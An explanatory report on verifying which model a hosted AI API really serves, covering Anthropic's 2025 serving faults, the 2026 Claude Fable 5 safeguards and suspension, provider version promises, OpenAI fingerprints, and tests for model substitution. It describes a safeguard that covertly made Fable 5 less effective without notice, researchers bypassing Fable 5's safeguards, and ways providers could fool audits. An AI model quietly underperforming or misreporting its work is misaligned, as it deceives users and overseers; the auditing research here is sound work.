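Anthropic runs its Claude models on Amazon's Trainium chips, NVIDIA's GPUs and Google's TPUs. It sells access through its own API and through the resellers Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud's Vertex AI. In August and September 2025, three faults in this infrastructure overlapped, and the quality of Claude's responses declined. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published that September, attributes the decline entirely to infrastructure bugs.

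| Fault | Models affected | Began | Repair on Anthropic's API |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary requests went to servers set up for very long ones | Sonnet 4 | 5 August | New routing logic from 4 September |
| Servers favoured tokens that should rarely appear | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | 25 August | Rollback on 2 September |
| A compiler bug corrupted the choice of the next token | Haiku 3.5; possibly Opus 3 and Sonnet 4 | 25 or 26 August | Rollbacks from 4 September |

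The routing fault arose while Anthropic was preparing some servers to accept up to a million tokens (words or parts of words) at once. At first, 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests went to these servers by mistake. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread the load sent more requests there, and the share reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server while using Anthropic's programming agent. A user whose request went to the wrong server was likely to have the next one go there too.

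Misrouting peaked at 0.18% of requests on Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004% on Vertex AI. Someone who tested Sonnet 4 through Vertex AI at the end of August would have learned almost nothing about the service Claude Code users were getting.

The other two faults affected the last step in producing text. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the serving software picks one. A wrong setting on the TPU servers occasionally gave a high probability to a token that made no sense in context. As a result, a few users who asked a question in English got Thai or Chinese characters in the middle of the answer, and some code had obvious syntax errors.

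The compiler bug, which had a longer history, sometimes made the serving software drop the most likely token. To avoid nonsense, the software picks at random from only the most likely tokens, whose probabilities together reach a threshold such as 99%. Claude's probabilities were 16-bit numbers, but the TPU compiler, which translates the model's program into instructions for the chip, could convert some operations to 32 bits for speed. The bug occurred when two operations then gave different results for which token was most likely.

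Anthropic had found the symptom in December 2024 and added a workaround. In late August 2025 it rewrote the code and removed the workaround, believing that the rewrite had fixed the cause. But the workaround had also been hiding a bug in the fast, approximate method used to find the most likely tokens. That method sometimes returned completely wrong results, depending on factors such as how many requests the chips were processing together and whether debugging tools were on. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time. Anthropic does not say what percentage of requests were affected by this fault or by the stray characters.

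Users began to report worse answers in early August. Anthropic couldn't at first distinguish these reports from the usual complaints, and opened an investigation late in the month. Its evaluations didn't detect the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Its privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users hadn't reported. On 12 September, Anthropic announced on its status page (*Model output quality*, 2025) that it had identified the causes and deployed mitigations. It linked to the postmortem on 17 September, six weeks after the routing fault began.

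A build record signed in late July would have passed every check during those six weeks. A dated snapshot name wouldn't have revealed the faults either, since Anthropic hadn't released a new version under the old name. A digest of the weights would have been the same before, during and after the stray-character fault and the compiler bug. It's less certain that the digest would have stayed the same during the routing fault, because the postmortem doesn't specify whether the long-context servers held the same weight files as the others.

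A digest of the serving software would have changed when Anthropic deployed the faulty code, but it would also change with every harmless deployment. It might not have revealed the routing fault, because each server could have been running the software Anthropic intended for it while requests went to the wrong server.

The repairs didn't fully restore the old configuration. Anthropic switched to an exact method for finding the most likely tokens. It warned that this could slightly change which tokens fell inside the threshold, so a few users might benefit from adjusting their settings.

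Providers also change this layer on purpose. According to OpenAI, it made GPT-5.2 about 40% faster for API customers in February 2026 without changing the weights. In March it fixed a small bug in how GPT-5.4 processed images and expected the fix to improve some answers. Neither change came with a new model name.

### Claude Fable 5, June and July 2026

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 for general use and Claude Mythos 5 for a small group of cybersecurity partners. Its launch post describes them as the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 has classifiers, separate AI systems that detect potential misuse and stop the main model from responding. Anthropic removed those safeguards in some areas for Mythos 5. A digest of the weights would presumably be identical for both, so a verifier who had only the digest couldn't tell which product had answered.

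The classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (collecting a model's answers to train a competing model). When they flagged a request, a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered it instead, and the user saw a notice. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

The switch was automatic in Anthropic's own apps but not in the API, which most agents use. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a flagged API request returned an ordinary response with the stop reason "refusal" and usually no content. To have another model answer, a developer had to list one to three *fallback models* in the request, and the response identified the model that had answered.

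An agent with such a list can change models in the middle of a task. After one fallback, the API may send later requests in the same conversation straight to the fallback model for about an hour. If a classifier stops Fable 5 partway through a streamed answer, the fallback model continues from the partial text, so a single answer can contain text from two models. The first event in that stream lists Fable 5, so a log that keeps only that event will wrongly attribute the whole answer to Fable 5. The UK AI Security Institute's *Fallbacks* documents an evaluation tool from the institute that records the serving model for each generation.

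If the builder lists the fallback models in the agent's settings file, the build record can show which models the builder allowed, but not which one answered a particular request. A later version of Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* adds a `"default"` setting, which lets Anthropic pick the fallback model based on the type of refusal. An archive with that setting contains a second reference whose target the provider can change. Anthropic has already changed its choices in the apps, where biology requests now go to Opus 5, according to its *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*.

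At launch, Fable 5 would still answer requests about building frontier language models, but one safeguard would deliberately make it less effective without notifying users. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, quotes the methods from the system card, Anthropic's technical report on the models. They included rewriting the prompt, adding steering vectors (which shift the model's internal activity while it runs) and fine-tuning a small number of parameters. Anthropic expected the safeguard to affect about 0.03% of traffic.

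Critics objected that a tool should either do what they asked or tell them that it wouldn't (Fortune, 2026). By 11 June Anthropic had apologised and promised to make the safeguard visible, in a statement to Wired (quoted in Willison, 2026). While the safeguard was hidden, the response would presumably have listed Fable 5 as the serving model. A digest of the main weights would have missed a rewritten prompt or a steering vector, and also the fine-tuning if Anthropic stored the fine-tuned parameters in a separate file.

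At 5:21 pm Eastern time the next day, 12 June, Anthropic received an export-control directive that barred all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States, from both models, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone and published the statement that day. The directive followed a report in which Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic objected that weaker public models could find the same vulnerabilities.

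That evening, Willison ran a script that called `claude-fable-5` about once a minute. The script got its last answer shortly before 9:58 pm Eastern time. A minute later, the API returned a 404 error with the advice to use Opus 4.8.

An agent that had only this name in its settings stopped working. A fallback list in the request would probably not have kept it running, because only a refusal by a classifier triggers the fallback. The agent needed either code that tried another model after an error or an operator who changed the name by hand. Easton describes a change by hand in *A US export directive swapped the model running me*, written in the voice of an agent called ColonistOne. Its operator in Britain moved it to Opus 4.8, and the only public sign of the model was a profile field that the operator had typed in. Easton argues that the provider should sign every response rather than leave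 this to the operator.

An agent that stops is an easier case for a verifier than one that switches models. If a shop's refund agent returned errors, the shop would soon notice, and no untested model would be deciding refunds. If the agent switched to Opus 4.8 instead, refunds would continue, and the shop might not learn that a different model was applying its policy.

Fable 5 was released three days before its suspension, so no build record from the previous week could have contained its name. A record signed on 10 June would still have passed the check on 13 June, when the agent couldn't get any answers, because the check never contacts the provider. A digest of the weights wouldn't have shown the suspension either, because Anthropic had withdrawn access to the model without changing it.

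The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide on 1 July (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Agents that reached the model through Amazon, Google or Microsoft may have waited longer, since Anthropic promised those platforms only that it would restore access as quickly as possible.

The service came back under its old name with a new classifier. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the classifier blocks the Amazon researchers' technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. The announcement mentions no retraining of the model, so the digest of the weights was probably the same in July as in June. A coding agent that passed its tests on 10 June could still have met more refusals in July or, if it had a fallback list, received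 more of its answers from Opus 4.8.

Anthropic revised the safeguards again on 6 August, when it updated the biology classifier on its own platform. Bedrock, Vertex AI and Microsoft Foundry were to follow, so for a time the same model name came with different safeguards depending on where the customer bought access.

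## Version names and backend fingerprints from model providers

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish rules about which model names may move to a new version and how long a model will stay available. A builder who follows these rules can avoid some surprises, such as an alias that suddenly switches to a more flattering model. OpenAI has also returned a short code, the system fingerprint, with many of its responses to identify the backend that produced them.

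### What a fixed name covers

Anthropic makes the most detailed promise. According to its *Model IDs and versioning*, each model ID refers to one snapshot, and the company never updates the weights or configuration behind an existing ID. The promise doesn't cover the serving infrastructure, including the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic, and Anthropic warns that changes there occasionally cause minor differences in behaviour.

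These exclusions are large enough to cover the faults of August and September 2025, which were in the router and the sampling logic, and the July and August 2026 updates to Fable 5, which were to its classifiers. None of them broke the promise. "Minor" is a poor description of a classifier that refuses a request outright. Anthropic doesn't define "configuration", so it's unclear whether a hidden system prompt counts.

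In October 2025 Anthropic also promised that models with the same snapshot date were identical on every platform. The current document doesn't repeat that promise. It presumably covered only the model itself, since the routing fault had just affected Amazon Bedrock and Vertex AI to very different degrees.

Since the Claude 4.6 generation, Anthropic's model IDs have had no date, and `claude-sonnet-4-6` refers to a single snapshot. On Anthropic's own API, `claude-sonnet-4-5` is instead an alias for the newest dated snapshot of that version. The two names have the same format, so a verifier who finds one in a build record has to check Anthropic's documentation to learn whether it could later refer to a different snapshot.

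OpenAI puts dates in many of its snapshot names and recommends pinning them. Under *Backward compatibility* in a 2025 version of its API reference, it warned developers that the same prompt could work differently after a move from `gpt-4o-2024-05-13` to `gpt-4o-2024-08-06`, and advised them to also run their own evaluations. The advice implies that a snapshot's weights stay the same, but OpenAI doesn't specify there what else does. It has changed serving software and image processing under existing names.

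OpenAI states explicitly that the model behind some aliases will change. When it updated `chat-latest` on 24 November 2026, it said it would keep replacing the underlying snapshot regularly and recommended its GPT-6.2 models for production use.

Google makes the weakest promise. It divides Gemini model names into stable, preview, latest and experimental, and says only that stable models "usually don't change". A "latest" name is an alias that moves with each release. Google pointed `gemini-flash-latest` at a preview model in January 2026 and at Gemini 3.5 Flash in May.

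Google had promised two weeks' notice by email before each such switch. Tech Dev Notes' *Gemini Docs*, a log of changes to Google's documentation, records that on 20 July 2026 Google reworded the promise to cover breaking changes. A new model that accepts the same requests but answers them differently may not count as a breaking change.

### Retirement and rerouting

A snapshot name is useful only until the provider retires the model. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models and three for specialised variants, but may give as little as two weeks for previews. These periods can be shorter where safety or compliance requires it. In *Model deprecations*, Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice for publicly released models and advises customers of cloud platforms to check which dates apply there.

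| Provider | What a snapshot or stable name fixes | What the provider may still change | Minimum notice of retirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A "pinned" version, not defined further | Not listed; in practice, serving software | 6 months, 3 months or about 2 weeks, by type of model |
| Anthropic | Weights and "configuration" | Router, safety classifiers, sampling logic | 60 days |
| Google | A model that "usually" stays the same | Not listed | 2 weeks for previews |

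OpenAI seems to have given less than its own minimum of six months' notice for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. On 14 October 2026 it announced that `gpt-4o-2024-08-06`, `gpt-4o-2024-11-20` and `gpt-4.1-2025-04-14` would shut down three months later, on 14 January 2027. Its deprecations page gives no reason.

In December 2025, Google's *Gemini deprecations* defined a shut-down model as completely turned off. An agent that still used the model's name would have received an error. Google has since begun to redirect such requests, for a preview model in March 2026 and for two stable models on 8 October. Requests for `gemini-3.7-flash` now go to Gemini 3.8 Flash. Google had released Gemini 3.7 Flash eight weeks before the switch, and its release notes contain no advance warning.

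On 18 September, Google told users that its Gemini 2.5 models were not deprecated. Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, which republishes Google's announcements, shows that Google deprecated two of those models on 2 November. Since 1 December, requests for `gemini-2.5-pro` have gone to Gemini 3.8 Flash, which has different rates and doesn't accept some of the old settings. Requests for `gemini-4-argon`, released in October, will go to another model from 15 December.

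When a provider reroutes an agent's requests to another model, the agent keeps working under a valid build record, even though its builder may never have tested that model. Whether this happens can depend on where the customer buys access. On Google Cloud, a request for a retired model typically returns a 404 error. In a post on Google's forum, *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite retirement date*, a developer reported finding a retirement date of 20 October 2026 for that model on Google Cloud, but none on the Gemini API.

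### OpenAI's system fingerprint

A snapshot name covers at most the model and some of its settings. OpenAI's `system_fingerprint` field was supposed to reflect the rest of the backend too. OpenAI's *Create chat completion* defines it as representing "the backend configuration that the model runs with". OpenAI offered it with `seed`, a number that developers can send to make the model's random choices as repeatable as possible. If two identical requests with the same seed got different answers, a change in the fingerprint could explain why.

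OpenAI doesn't publish how it computes the system fingerprint. According to Vincent Schmalbach's developer guide *What Is a System Fingerprint in LLM APIs?*, it can reflect the model snapshot, serving software, numerical settings and hardware. A new value doesn't show which of them changed.

vLLM, an open-source program for serving models, documents what its fingerprint contains: the program's version, the way the model is divided among chips, and eight characters of a hash of the model's identity, quantisation and other settings. But the operator can replace the fingerprint with any text, so a customer of a dishonest host would learn nothing from it.

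OpenAI has now deprecated both `system_fingerprint` and `seed`. Its newer Responses API, which it recommends for new projects, doesn't return the fingerprint at all.

### Two months of fingerprints

Ristea and Mavroudis measured how stable the field was between 11 March and 10 May 2026. They called six OpenAI model names (two aliases and four dated snapshots). Each measurement consisted of 100 identical requests to one name. They took an average of roughly two measurements a day for each name, collecting 11,600 responses per name and 69,600 in all.

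The fingerprint can depend on what the user sends as well as on the backend, so every request used the same prompt, seed and token limit, with the temperature (the degree of randomness) set to 0. All requests came from one American account, through a stable internet address in a data centre. Any variation in the fingerprint should therefore have come from OpenAI's side.

| Model name | Type | Distinct fingerprints | Share of the commonest one |
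|---|---|---|---|
| `gpt-4.1` | Alias | 223 | 7.2% |
| `gpt-4.1-2025-04-14` | Snapshot | 163 | 8.4% |
| `gpt-4o` | Alias | 137 | 10.4% |
| `gpt-4o-2024-08-06` | Snapshot | 129 | 10.2% |
| `gpt-4o-2024-11-20` | Snapshot | 77 | 14.8% |
| `gpt-4o-2024-05-13` | Snapshot | 37 | 18.8% |

Even the steadiest name, a snapshot from May 2024, returned 37 different values.

Ristea and Mavroudis also compared the sets of values. The alias `gpt-4o` and the August 2024 snapshot shared 121 values, or 88% of the alias's values and 94% of the snapshot's. According to OpenAI's documentation, the alias pointed to that snapshot at the time, which fits this overlap. The alias `gpt-4.1` and its April 2025 snapshot shared 156 values, or 70% of the alias's values and 96% of the snapshot's. No other pair of names shared any values.

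For GPT-4.1, the alias returned 67 values that never appeared under the snapshot's name, while the snapshot returned only 7 that never appeared under the alias. If both names had drawn on the same servers in the same way, the two counts should have been closer. Perhaps OpenAI sent some of the alias's traffic to servers that rarely or never handled requests for the snapshot. The percentages count distinct values rather than responses, so the unmatched 30% may have accounted for a small part of the traffic.

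### What the counts can and can't establish

Ristea and Mavroudis conclude that the fingerprint can't serve as a stable reference, and their data support this. Suppose a shop saved the fingerprint of one response when it tested its agent, and later compared it with another. If both were random draws from the two months, the chance of a match would be

Σ pₖ² ≤ max pₖ

where pₖ is the share of responses with fingerprint k. The sum can't exceed the largest share, because the shares add up to 1. The chance of a match is therefore at most 18.8% for the May 2024 snapshot and 7.2% for `gpt-4.1`. A shop that repeated its tests after every mismatch would hardly ever stop testing.

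They also argue that the figures undermine the assumption that dated names give a consistent serving configuration. This follows only if every difference in software or hardware counts as an inconsistency. The fingerprint doesn't show whether a difference was material, and the paper doesn't report the answers returned with each fingerprint. Each measurement used 100 identical requests, so comparing the answers could have shown whether those with different fingerprints also differed in content.

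The data don't show that OpenAI replaced the weights of any pinned model. New weights could produce a new fingerprint, but so could a software update or a different type of chip. New weights probably don't explain most of the variation, because OpenAI would have had to install dozens of versions of a two-year-old model within two months. Slight differences in set-up across a large group of servers are a simpler explanation. A single replacement could still have gone unnoticed among so many fingerprints. The published counts pool the whole period, so they don't show whether the fingerprints under any model name all changed on one day.

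An unchanged fingerprint is also weak evidence that the system hasn't changed. Schmalbach notes that developers have received different outputs with the same seed and fingerprint. OpenAI hasn't documented whether a new safety filter or hidden prompt would alter the value.

Still, the fingerprint did carry some information about the model, since no two of the four snapshots shared a value in this sample. If OpenAI had moved the `gpt-4o` alias to the November 2024 snapshot in April, the alias would presumably have started to return that snapshot's values. A builder who sampled both names regularly could have noticed the move, though a single response might have had a value not previously seen under either name.

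The measurement covers one provider, one account and older models. Three of the four snapshots will shut down in January, and after that nobody will be able to repeat the measurement on them through the standard API.

### What a builder gains by recording them

A builder who puts a snapshot name in the agent's settings doesn't get a new model when the provider moves an alias. The shop that installs the agent can also hold the provider to a published promise and look up how long the model will be available. OpenAI's API returns a `shutdown_date` for models it plans to retire, so the shop's software could warn staff weeks before the agent stops working. Soto Valero recommends pinning everything an application depends on in one lockfile, a file that lists exact versions. An agent's dependencies include the model, the prompt, the tools and any document index.

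The agent's settings give only the model name it requests. Schmalbach advises developers to also log the model name returned in each response. A mismatch between the two names could expose rerouting like Google's if the provider reports the new name.

The fingerprint belongs in the same log, not the build record, because it can change between responses. Schmalbach also recommends logging the sampling settings, request ID and time, and rerunning a set of representative tests when the fingerprint changes. For a model name with more than a hundred fingerprints, that would mean constant testing, and the log is more useful for tracing a fault after it appears. If most of the refund agent's wrong decisions on one afternoon had the same fingerprint, the builder could suspect a particular group of servers and send OpenAI the request IDs. Such a field might have helped Anthropic's customers in August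 2025, when only some servers gave bad answers.

Builders who use the Responses API can keep the same log without the fingerprint. Either log is only as reliable as the company that answers the requests. The fingerprint is not cryptographic proof, so a reseller that substituted a cheaper model could return the expected name with a fingerprint copied from a genuine response.

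## Testing a hosted model from outside

A shop that doesn't want to rely on ModelCo's version names can send the model questions and check the answers for signs that the model has changed. It needs only an ordinary account. But language models usually pick their words partly at random, so an unchanged model can answer the same question differently each time, and the shop has to compare many answers.

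### Comparing two sets of answers

Let P(y | x) be the probability that a reference model gives answer y to prompt x, and Q(y | x) the probability that the hosted model gives it. The null hypothesis is that P and Q are equal for every prompt in the test. The shop collects answers from both models and rejects the hypothesis if the two sets differ by more than chance would explain. The test's *false-alarm rate* is the probability that it flags a service when P and Q are equal, and its *power* is the probability that it flags a service when they differ.

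Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, put the problem in this form. They measured the difference with the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a distance between two distributions:

MMD(P, Q) = E[k(z, z′)] + E[k(w, w′)] − 2E[k(z, w)]

Here z and z′ are prompts with answers from the reference, w and w′ are prompts with answers from the hosted model, and E means the average. The function k measures how similar two answers are. In the version that worked best, k is zero if the prompts differ, and otherwise it counts the positions where both answers have the same token. If each word were one token, "Refund approved today" and "Refund refused today" would score 2 as answers to the same prompt. The first two terms measure similarity within each set, and the third measures similarity between the sets.

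Suppose the refund agent's model answers a borderline case with one word, and it approved 90% of the time in March and 60% in May. Two March answers agree with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, two May answers with probability 0.52, and a March answer and a May answer with probability 0.58. The MMD is 0.82 + 0.52 − 2 × 0.58 = 0.18. If the model hadn't changed, the MMD would be 0.

An MMD estimate from a limited sample is rarely exactly 0, so the shop needs to know how large it could get by chance. In a permutation test, a program mixes the two sets of answers, splits them at random into two new sets and recomputes the MMD, perhaps a thousand times. If the model hasn't changed, the original split is another random split. The p-value is the share of random splits with an MMD at least as large as the original one. The shop rejects the null hypothesis if the p-value is below a limit such as 1%.

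The test had a median power of 77.4% against quantised and watermarked copies of open-weights models, using 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each. Gao and colleagues then tried it on 31 commercial endpoints that served Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, and it flagged 11. Each audit cost at most a dollar. Liang is a co-founder of Together AI, whose endpoints all passed. Gao and colleagues disclose his role and say that no provider saw the results before publication.

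A flag doesn't show what caused the difference. Perplexity's version of Llama-3 8B was about as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. That could mean Perplexity was running a different model, but its answers also varied less than the reference's, which a lower temperature on the right weights could cause.

### Partial substitution and recognisable tests

In 2025 Cai and colleagues compared several ways to detect model substitution, including text classifiers, benchmark scores and the MMD test. Classifiers trained to tell an original model's answers from those of a quantised copy were right about 50% of the time, no better than chance. The MMD test did better, but lost power when the provider substituted the model on only some requests.

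The formula shows why. If a provider diverts a share ρ of requests to a substitute with distribution R, customers receive the mixture Q = (1 − ρ)P + ρR. The MMD is a squared distance, so

MMD(P, Q) = ρ² · MMD(P, R)

A provider that diverts only a tenth of its requests therefore reduces the distance to a hundredth of what it would otherwise be. In the refund example, the distance would fall from 0.18 to 0.0018, which is too small to distinguish from chance with 250 answers.

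Cai and colleagues also considered that a provider could recognise the test and answer known benchmark questions with the genuine model and everything else with a cheaper one. The MMD test is fairly easy to recognise because it sends the same prompt about ten times. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* describes a method designed to avoid such patterns. The auditor runs an authentic copy of the model locally and compares the hosted model with it. This method needs only one hosted answer per prompt, and the prompts can be ordinary user requests.

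A shop can hide its test questions among real refund requests, using the same system prompt and tools, so that ModelCo would have to divert real customers' requests along with the test questions. The test would then also cover the behaviour the shop cares about. ModelCo could still handle refund requests correctly and change the model's answers on some other subject, but the shop might not mind.

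Cai and colleagues found that when a provider returns log probabilities (the model's scores for possible tokens), they give stronger evidence than text. They also discussed trusted hardware as an alternative to outside tests.

### API-TAIL

Honest providers also change the distribution of answers by choosing different temperatures, penalising repeated words and adding default system prompts, often without documenting it. A test for substitution has to tolerate these changes. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, October 2026) presents a method based on how they differ from partial substitution. An honest setting tends to shift every answer in a batch a little, while partial substitution adds a few answers that remain odd however the auditor adjusts for the settings.

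The auditor needs the weights of the claimed model and one answer to each of, say, 200 prompts. The method has four steps:

1. **Score each answer.** The auditor runs the claimed model on the returned text to find the probability it would have given each token at temperature T. The negative logarithm of that probability is the token's surprisal, sₜ(T). The auditor subtracts Hₜ(T), the average surprisal of the model's own choices at that point, adds up the differences and divides by the standard deviation: z(T) = Σ(sₜ − Hₜ) / √(Σσₜ²), where σₜ² is the variance of the surprisal. A typical answer scores near 0. An answer full of words that the claimed model would rarely choose gets a high score.
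2. **Align the temperature.** The auditor tries every temperature from 0.30 to 1.80 in steps of 0.01 and keeps the one at which the scores of the whole batch add up to almost zero. This removes most of the shift from honest settings.
3. **Count the outliers.** K is the number of answers that still score above 3.
4. **Compare K with a threshold.** Beforehand, the auditor generates answers from the claimed model under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations and simulates many honest audits of each. The threshold is the 95th percentile of K under whichever configuration produces the most outliers. The auditor flags the endpoint if K is higher.

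Mei and colleagues collected 143,955 responses through OpenRouter, a marketplace for model access. They measured false alarms on 26 apparently honest endpoints that served Qwen3.8-27B or Gemma-4-31B-it. To measure power, they mixed real answers from cheaper models into batches of genuine ones. With 200 requests, a tenth of them substituted, the results for the main substitutes were:

| Claimed model | Requests | Substitute | Power | Highest false-alarm rate |
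|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | Short answers, fixed settings | Qwen3.6-27B | 33% | 3.5% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Longer answers, default settings | Qwen3.6-27B | 69% | 0.2% |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | Short answers, fixed settings | Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 89% | 0.3% |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | Longer answers, default settings | Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 100% | 6.9% |

Power was at least 69% in 13 of the 16 combinations of substitute and request type. On the short answers, the MMD test and the rank-based test had no power once Mei and colleagues calibrated them for the same range of honest settings.

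API-TAIL did worst at detecting Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release of the claimed model, when the developer's own platform served it with default settings. It almost never detected the substitution, even when the older model gave a quarter of 400 answers. When another provider served the same older model, API-TAIL detected it 69% of the time from 200 requests, with the older model answering 10% of them. How a host serves a substitute can therefore affect detection as much as which model it substitutes.

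The false-alarm rates assume that the endpoints classed as honest were honest and that the list of legitimate configurations was complete. Mei and colleagues classed endpoints using their documentation and a short test of whether they obeyed the temperature setting, so they could have mistaken an endpoint that quietly substituted models and passed the audit for an honest one. When the list omitted the repetition and presence penalties, the method flagged the Qwen developer's own endpoint in 27% of audits with short answers. Even with the full list, it flagged an endpoint that openly adds its own system prompt in 79% to 99% of audits. A shop may want to know about a new hidden prompt, but adding one isn't model substitution.

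### Diverting one request in a hundred

Suppose that a reseller diverts 1% of requests at random and an auditor sends 200 probes. The probability that every probe goes to the genuine model is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%, so the probability that at least one goes to the substitute is

1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 87%

The auditor may still fail to catch the reseller, because the auditor doesn't know which answer came from the substitute, and that answer may look normal. If the refund agent asks whether a 40-day-old order qualifies, both models will probably answer no.

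A clearly unusual answer isn't enough to flag an endpoint, because genuine models produce some too. API-TAIL's thresholds for 200 answers ranged from 5 to 8 outliers, so the auditor needs at least 6. On average, only 2 of the 200 answers would come from the substitute, and the probability that 6 or more do is about 1.6%. Even if every diverted answer was an outlier, the auditor would miss the diversion more than 98% of the time unless genuine answers supplied some of the outliers.

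Sending more probes may not solve the problem. A threshold of 5 in 200 implies that roughly 1% of genuine answers are outliers under the least favourable honest configuration. As the number of probes grows, the threshold, as a percentage of probes, falls toward that 1%. A reseller whose genuine answers contained almost no outliers could therefore divert 1% of its requests and stay close to the limit indefinitely. To detect such a small share, the auditor would have to know the reseller's honest settings and calibrate the threshold for those alone.

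### Unofficial resellers

Fully substituted models are easier to detect, and some resellers appear to sell them. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) audited what they call shadow APIs. These services use their own credentials to sell access to proprietary models, often in countries that the official provider doesn't serve, and don't document where they send requests. The researchers found 17 such services in the code of 187 academic papers, 116 of which had passed peer review.

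Between September and December 2025, the researchers tested eight models on each of three popular services, 24 endpoints in all. Their main tool was LLMmap, which sends a set of chosen questions and finds the closest match in a database of known models. For 11 of the 24 endpoints, the closest match was not the model the service claimed to sell. Three more matched the right model but with unusually large differences. The researchers also built six endpoints, three of them with a known substitute, and LLMmap was right in 96% of trials on these.

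Some of the matches are doubtful. Two services appeared to answer requests for GPT-5 with GLM-4-9B, a small open-weights model, but they scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below the official API on a hard mathematics contest. A model of that size would normally do much worse. LLMmap always returns the nearest entry in its database, and the real model may have been missing from it. In two other cases, GPT-4o appeared to replace GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 appeared to replace GPT-5-mini, though a reseller would have no obvious reason to substitute a more expensive model. The audit is good evidence that many of these endpoints didn't behave like the official ones, but weaker evidence of which models they ran.

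An endpoint can also pass the identity check and still give worse answers. All three services passed the check for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but they scored about 37% on questions from the US medical licensing exam, while the official API scored 83.8%. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the services ran the real model with its reasoning switched off or cut short to save money.

Other methods use the official API as the reference. *KBF* (2026) uses questions about facts near the limit of the claimed model's knowledge, where two models are likely to give different answers but each answers consistently. It detected all 155 substitutions in its main experiment, raised no false alarms on 16 genuine endpoints, and flagged 7 of 28 endpoints on real reseller platforms.

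*KBF*'s results concern complete swaps, and other changes can look like a swap. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) reports an audit method that estimates what share of answers came from another model. When every answer did, it estimated 53% on average and flagged 78% of cases. With the model unchanged, it flagged a small temperature change 8% of the time and a switch between minimal and high reasoning effort 61% of the time.

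### Closed models and earlier answers

What a test can establish depends on where the reference answers come from:

| Source of the reference | What a difference would show | What a match would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Public weights that the auditor runs | The host doesn't serve these weights in a known configuration | Small or partial substitution |
| The provider's official API | The reseller's service differs from the provider's | Whether the provider itself serves the model it names |
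| The same API at an earlier date | The service has changed since then | Whether it served the named model at either date |

API-TAIL needs the claimed model's weights, so it can't test ModelCo's model. If the shop buys access directly from ModelCo, it can only compare new answers with earlier ones from ModelCo. If those earlier answers came from a cheaper model, every later test will pass as long as ModelCo keeps using it. The shop can still find out whether the service has changed since March, which is what it needs to know if it tested the agent then, but not whether ModelCo ever served the model it named.

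Such monitoring can cost about 14 cents a year per endpoint at GPT-4.1 prices. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent a single letter, "x", once an hour and recorded the log probabilities of the most likely first tokens in the reply. In laboratory tests, the method could detect a single step of fine-tuning, the smallest amount of extra training. However, only 23% of the endpoints they reached on OpenRouter returned log probabilities, which the method needs.

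Researchers monitored 189 endpoints for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weights models. When they asked four providers about some of these, two didn't reply and two declined to give details. They found no changes on OpenAI's 19 endpoints. One of these, `gpt-4o-2024-08-06`, returned 129 different backend fingerprints the following spring. The two measurements cover different periods, and the monitoring ignored small shifts, but together they suggest that backends with different fingerprints can give very similar answers.

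*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a test for endpoints that return only text. The tester looks for prompts on which two tokens are tied as the model's most likely output. At temperature 0, a model should always return its most likely token, but tiny numerical differences between runs make the reply alternate between tied tokens. Almost any change to the weights breaks the tie, and the model then returns the same token every time.

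The auditor finds such prompts by trial and error. It sends many short prompts three times each, keeps those that get more than one reply, and samples each of them 50 times as a reference. If two tokens are equally likely and the model hasn't changed, three later samples will still all show the same token with probability 2 × (½)³, or 25%, so a result from one prompt on one day is weak evidence of a change. The researchers averaged over five prompts and counted only changes that lasted at least four days. Of 53 endpoints, 8 changed within 23 days. A public changelog confirmed one of these changes, in which Together AI had redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different model with 14 billion parameters.

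Neither method can distinguish new weights from new serving software or hardware. This may be an advantage for a shop, since faults like those at Anthropic in August 2025 didn't involve new weights. A detected change would justify repeating the agent's own tests but not accusing the provider.

Both methods are also easy to recognise and obstruct. A provider could store the reply to "x" and return it every time. In September 2025 OpenAI began requiring at least 16 output tokens for GPT-4.1 models called through OpenRouter, which made one-token checks there more expensive, whatever the reason for the rule. Chauvin and colleagues argue that special treatment of test prompts would risk inconsistencies elsewhere and damage a provider's reputation more than an undisclosed update would. That risk may deter a large company more than an anonymous reseller, which has little reputation to lose.

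### Watermarked reasoning summaries

If the provider cooperates, an auditor can get evidence from a single response. Some services hide a model's full reasoning and show users a short summary of it beside the answer. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, October 2026) describes SUMMARK, a system that puts a hidden statistical mark in these summaries.

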